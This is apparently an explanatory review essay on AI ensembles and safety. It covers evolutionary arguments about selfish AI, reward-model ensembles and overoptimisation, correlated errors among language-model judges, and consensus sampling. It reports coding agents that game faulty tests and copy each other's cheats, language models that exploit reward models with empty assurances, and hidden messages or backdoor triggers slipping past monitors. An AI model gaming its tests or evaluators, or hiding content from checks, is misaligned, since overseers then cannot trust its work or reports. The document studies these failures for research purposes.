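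Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding, and this satisfies the conditions as fully as selection in the wild does. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, as they still do with AI systems. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, because an army could select the most lethal systems. They agree with Hendrycks about systems that escape human control and copy themselves in competition with one another.

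Both sides of this dispute assume differential reproduction but disagree about which traits it would favour. Neither argument applies to the members of a plain deep ensemble, though either could apply to successive generations of products that contain ensembles.

One possible objection to the domestication argument is that an intelligent system could work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. But selection only spreads variants that have already arisen some other way, and one selfish system in 100 would be enough to start the process if hidden selfishness raised its score. Boudry and Friederich also point out that selfishness would have to build up over many generations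 without the designers noticing and selecting against it. The slow early growth in the gaming example makes such a build-up easier to imagine, but doesn't show that it is likely.

#### The lesson about goals

Davis's essay is a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues from evolution that a process can optimise for one thing and produce minds that want another. Evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet the concept of genetic fitness appears nowhere in human motives. He grants that gradient descent differs from natural selection but thinks the differences don't affect his argument.

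The optimist answers that breeding for chosen traits basically works, since people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. The pessimist brings up the aggressive hens and an experiment on insects. Researchers selected the insects for small populations, and they evolved to eat larvae instead of breeding less. The optimist replies that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about the pressures they apply. Developers can also give far more detailed guidance than breeders, by training a network on billions of examples of the outputs they want.

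The pessimist's lesson doesn't depend on differential reproduction. It applies to any process that evaluates minds by their behaviour, because many different motives can produce the same behaviour. It therefore applies to a single network trained by gradient descent and to each member of a deep ensemble.

Breeding works through differential reproduction, but the optimist's analogy relies on the breeder's freedom to decide what counts as success. Developers have that freedom whether they copy networks or train just one. The disagreement is about how well they can use it, and animal breeding provides only indirect evidence on that.

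#### Differences in what gets passed on

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that the outlook for AI is worse because gradient descent is less constrained than natural selection was. Natural selection had to fit the instructions for building a brain into a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts each of a network's billions of weights directly. Genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, and our ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to work that out. Making people who really cared about honesty was sometimes the simplest solution. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so Yudkowsky and Soares see less reason to expect it to produce AIs that care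 about honesty.

Copying successful networks can't favour an honest network over one that admits ignorance only on test-like questions, so it matters which of them training tends to produce. A limit on how much information is passed on might favour the simpler one. This argument doesn't depend on differential reproduction. Population-based training has differential reproduction but passes on all the weights, so it lacks the bottleneck that Yudkowsky and Soares think helped make some humans honest.

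Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the differences. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, and that alignment methods will then fail. Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned. Without culture, almost everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and differential reproduction only slightly changes the genes of the next generation. At two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Pope estimates that once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they had learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

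Developers don't normally run billions of learning steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. Pope therefore thinks AI systems have no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on. In this argument, differential reproduction is the slow process that culture overtook, but the conclusion depends on whether learning survives from one generation to the next.

The argument can be applied to methods that do copy networks. Evolutionary ensemble search is closer to Pope's picture of animals, since each child network inherits an architecture and then trains from random weights. Population-based training passes on the learned weights, so learning accumulates from the start, and we shouldn't expect the sudden change that might come if accumulation began later.

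Pope also disputes the lesson about goals. People today grow up in the modern environment rather than moving there after learning in the ancestral one, so Pope compares them and their ancestors to separate training runs. The comparison works for what people learn, but less well for the inherited reward system that guides their learning, which evolution shaped in the ancestral environment and which no longer tracks fitness well. In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope adds that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it. That advantage depends on seeing the behaviour, which is difficult when a network games its tests.

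### Cheating that spreads by imitation

A behaviour can also spread through a population without copying weights, if the members can see one another's work. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs by themselves. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

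Each problem came with a visible test that expected one wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating, which meant making the code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' previous submissions, each labeled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

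When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents in the same team share a problem and a history, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that seeing the cheat was the cause. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied only what they contained. Planting one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

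The label had a large effect. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests two compatible explanations: acceptance works as permission, and the record shows a method that passes a test that every honest attempt has failed.

To see how far a single cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks, each a group of 256 agents with fixed connections. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. When the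 honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% instead of 30% at the same point.

The spread depended heavily on the task, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records, because Vaid did not decide which agents would have cheating neighbours, except for those next to the planted cheater.

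These agents imitated behaviour they read about, and their weights never changed. Within most experiments, every live agent ran the same model, so there were no differences in weights for selection to act on. Agents did imitate accepted cheats more often than rejected ones, which is a kind of differential copying, but they copied a behaviour rather than a network. This is closer to Pope's account of culture than to population-based training.

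Imitation also preserved the trait less reliably than copied weights would, since copied weights carry a trait over without any conversation history or notes. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

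Imitation is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. The strength of the effect is unclear because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Imitation could become heritable if developers trained later models on a record that contained accepted cheats. The behaviour would then be in the weights, so anyone who copied the model would also copy the behaviour. Vaid leaves open whether training on such records would cause lasting misalignment.

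## What independent members protect against, and the errors they share

Training the members of an ensemble separately stops a harmful trait from spreading by copying. But some members may have the trait from the start, and a flaw in the training data can affect all of them. Research on reward models has tested this kind of protection most directly.

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and it learns scores that predict these choices:

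P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, or generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n sampling). Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

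### The first reward-model ensembles

If reward models overrate different answers, combining several of them should make exploitation harder. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores:

- The mean rule takes the average score.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

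The table applies them to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| Answer that exploits all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean rule ranks the answer that exploits one model above the sound answer. The two stricter rules reject the exploiting answer, but none of the rules rejects the answer that exploits all five models.

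Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. It labelled the training data for much smaller reward models, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The five members of each ensemble shared one pretrained language model and differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

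In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean rule still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the stricter rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the stricter rules reduced overoptimisation and, combined with a small penalty for departing from the original language model, prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger to prevent it, which noticeably reduced quality.

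*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from one network with three scoring layers and from three separate reward models. The single network needs much less computation. The result also suggests that reward models with a common pretrained ancestor may not gain much from being separate networks.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether it matters that ensemble members come from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. The pretraining seed also determined which part of a large text collection each model saw, so the pretrained models differed in both their data and their starting weights.

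The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks. For summaries of online posts, a larger reward model judged whether each chosen summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% for ensembles that varied the pretraining seed. A separate language model, which had not seen the preference data, also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation.

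Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared flaws that training could exploit. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, summaries were twice as long and copied twice as much from the original text. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, the language model learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

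An assistant trained for helpfulness learned to exploit the reward by writing about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. This happened with three of the five reward models used alone, and also with the average of all five. Averaging therefore did not remove a bias that was strong in only some of the members.

### Shared faults in later experiments

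Experiments from 2026 use evaluators that differ more, but the problem remains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems without showing it the right answers. An evaluator was asked whether each solution's answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer must be right.

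Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Averaging logarithms heavily penalizes an answer if even one evaluator assigns it a very low probability of being correct, so the successful tricks must have worked on most of the evaluators.

A little outside information helped more. When the researchers gave the evaluator the true answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and when they gave it 1%, accuracy fell only slightly.

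*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward, improvements in its score carry over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models therefore helps to the extent that the average is closer to the true reward than its members are.

If every judge makes the same error, no calculation based only on their scores can detect it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models each judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus that judge's error. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, its quality may be 8 with no errors, or 3 with every judge's error at +5. The scores are identical in both cases.

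Searching through more answers makes the problem worse. If judges' errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's and average out to zero, Afrin and Shihab show that the score of the best of K answers exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the error in the judges' average score. Take judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, v is 0.68 for five judges and 0.6 for an unlimited number. With five judges, the limit is 0.97 points for the best of two answers and 2.17 for the best of 32. Unlimited judges would lower the second figure only to 2.04.

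Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on 120 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers from a small language model. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average, including versions of the two stricter rules that Coste and colleagues had found useful.

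### How often language models make the same mistake

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, so together they were about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on less than one item in the whole test.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models had a correlation of 0.24 on average. At a correlation of 0.375, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones, compared with about 4.2 at 0.24. Different models therefore gave more protection than different seeds, although the figure for seeds comes from a single pair.

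In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) carried out larger surveys using multiple-choice tests. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33% agreement. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

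Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even two strangers would choose the same ones more often than chance. But plausible wrong answers don't fully explain the results, since pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than other pairs. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues controlled for shared companies and architectures.

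The same study simulated 20 employers who each rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If each employer ranked the applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not account for all of the difference.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

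similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is 0.36. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

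The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not hold for current ones. If it does, using one model to check another will become less effective as both improve.

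### When choosing beats voting

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 multiple-choice legal questions, and its results show how shared mistakes affect a vote.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
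| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

The vote scored almost ten percentage points higher than the average model, but four models beat it, the best of them by six points. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Correlated errors explain why the vote fell so far short of 98.4%, but they don't alone explain why it was less accurate than the best single model. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, yet each had one vote. Weaker models could therefore outvote the best one, especially when they shared a mistake.

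This result doesn't apply directly to deep ensembles, because the 15 models came from different developers. The members of a deep ensemble share one training recipe and, as Wang and Wang found, tend to be about equally good on familiar data, so choosing the best member gains little. Choosing also requires questions with known answers, which voting does not.

### One harmful member

Averaging gives each of M members a weight of 1/M, including a harmful one. Suppose one member of five always recommends a harmful action and the other four never do. The average gives that action a probability of 20%, so a system that samples its actions from the average would take it one time in five.

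Taking the most probable action is safer if the other members agree on what to do. But language models can often express a good answer in many ways. If the four safe members spread their probability equally over ten harmless answers, each of those gets 8% in the average, and the harmful answer is the most probable at 20%.

The geometric pool gives more protection here. If each safe member gives the harmful answer a probability of one in a million, and the harmful member gives each harmless answer that same probability, the pooled probability of the harmful answer is about 0.02%. But a harmful member can also rule out good answers by giving them very low probabilities.

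Adding members to an ordinary average doesn't reduce the expected influence of harmful ones. If one training run in 100 produces a harmful network, harmful members have an expected weight of 1% whatever the size of the ensemble. A single network has a 1% chance of being harmful, and if it is, it has full control. An ensemble of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful member, but each member has only 1% of the weight. Spreading the weight helps if a small influence does no damage, as when the system acts only on a clear majority, but not if the system samples its actions, because the overall chance of harm is then still 1%.

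### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that limits the influence of harmful models much more strictly. It is meant for dangers that inspection may miss, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text or a deliberate weakness in a program. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then works as follows:

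1. Pick one of the k models at random and generate an answer with it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain and output nothing.

Suppose that two of three models are safe and the third is harmful. The harmful model gives a dangerous answer a probability of 0.9, and each safe model gives it one in a million. A plain average of the models would produce this answer 30% of the time. Consensus sampling accepts an answer with a probability equal to the average of its two smallest probabilities divided by the average of all three, so it accepts the dangerous answer about once in 300,000 times that it comes up. If the safe models give a harmless answer probabilities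 of 0.2 and 0.1 and the harmful model gives it zero, the two averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so the algorithm accepts it half the time.

The guarantee follows from a cancellation. In any one attempt, an answer comes up with a probability equal to the average of all k, and step 3 divides by the same average. The chance of generating and accepting it is therefore the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safe models. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and R attempts gives

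risk of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody can recognise an unsafe answer. If each safe model has a risk of one in a million and R is 20, the overall risk is at most 20 in a million, whatever the other models do.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. How often depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, which is 12% for R = 20 and 0.5% for R = 50. A larger R means fewer abstentions but a weaker guarantee.

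The method makes demanding assumptions. At least s models must be safe on the question being asked, and the bound on abstention requires the safe models to be a majority. The user must be able to obtain each model's true probabilities. The guarantee applies to one answer at a time, so risk can build up over repeated use.

Overlap may be the hardest condition to meet. Two good models rarely write the same long text, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between existing models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. More similar models would overlap more, but they would also be more likely to share a dangerous fault. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models to get it past consensus sampling. But some prompts that override safety training already work on many models at once, and consensus sampling gives little protection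 against those.

### Whether separate seeds are separate enough

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has questioned how any consensus check could work with neural networks. He was discussing a proposal for an AI system that learns to imitate a person. The system keeps track of many hypotheses about what the person would do, acts when the leading hypotheses agree, and asks the person when they don't. A single harmless hypothesis among the leading ones would be enough to expose a harmful plan, because it would disagree.

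Demski objected that training a neural network follows a single path and ends with one hypothesis. Comparing snapshots from that path would take little extra compute, but Demski gave reasons to expect it to fail. The snapshots would be too similar for their agreement to mean much, and the older ones would often disagree only because they were worse. There would also be no reason to expect any of them to be harmless, since a harmful structure in the final network probably had precursors early in training. A consensus check therefore needs separate training runs with different random starts, which multiplies the compute needed for both training and use.

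Fort and colleagues' comparison of snapshots with independently trained networks supports this part of the argument, as does the fact that copies vary less when they separate late in training.

Demski also doubted that separate runs would be enough, because the same procedure may produce the same result each time. The proposal's defender replied that it would still be a real advance if harm required most of the hypotheses to be harmful and to coordinate, rather than just one harmful hypothesis. On this view, the remaining problem is getting sufficiently different hypotheses out of neural networks. Both points can be true, because the value of the check depends on how harmful networks are distributed across runs.

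Suppose we think that a training run has a 50% chance of producing a network that behaves dangerously in some unfamiliar situation. There are two very different ways this could be true:

| | One run is dangerous | All five runs are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Each run varies independently | 50% | 3% |
| The recipe makes every run dangerous or none | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, a check that needs only one safe member would almost always work with five members. In the second, the four extra training runs don't help. Even if runs do vary, the check requires many runs when the rate of dangerous results is high. If 99% of runs are dangerous, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of at least one safe network.

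Existing experiments suggest that both patterns occur. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* showed that some kinds of generalisation vary between seeds. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues varied in how much they raised scores for lists, but they all gave higher scores to long summaries and to summaries without numbers. Those shared biases probably came from the data or the task, which were the same for every member.

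Developers can find out whether a known behaviour varies with the seed by training a batch of networks with different seeds and counting how many show it. If almost none or almost all do, more seeds won't help, and the members need to differ in their data, architecture or training objective. This test doesn't work for a behaviour that nobody knows how to trigger, because all the members would pass every test whether the training recipe always produced safe networks or always produced dangerous ones.
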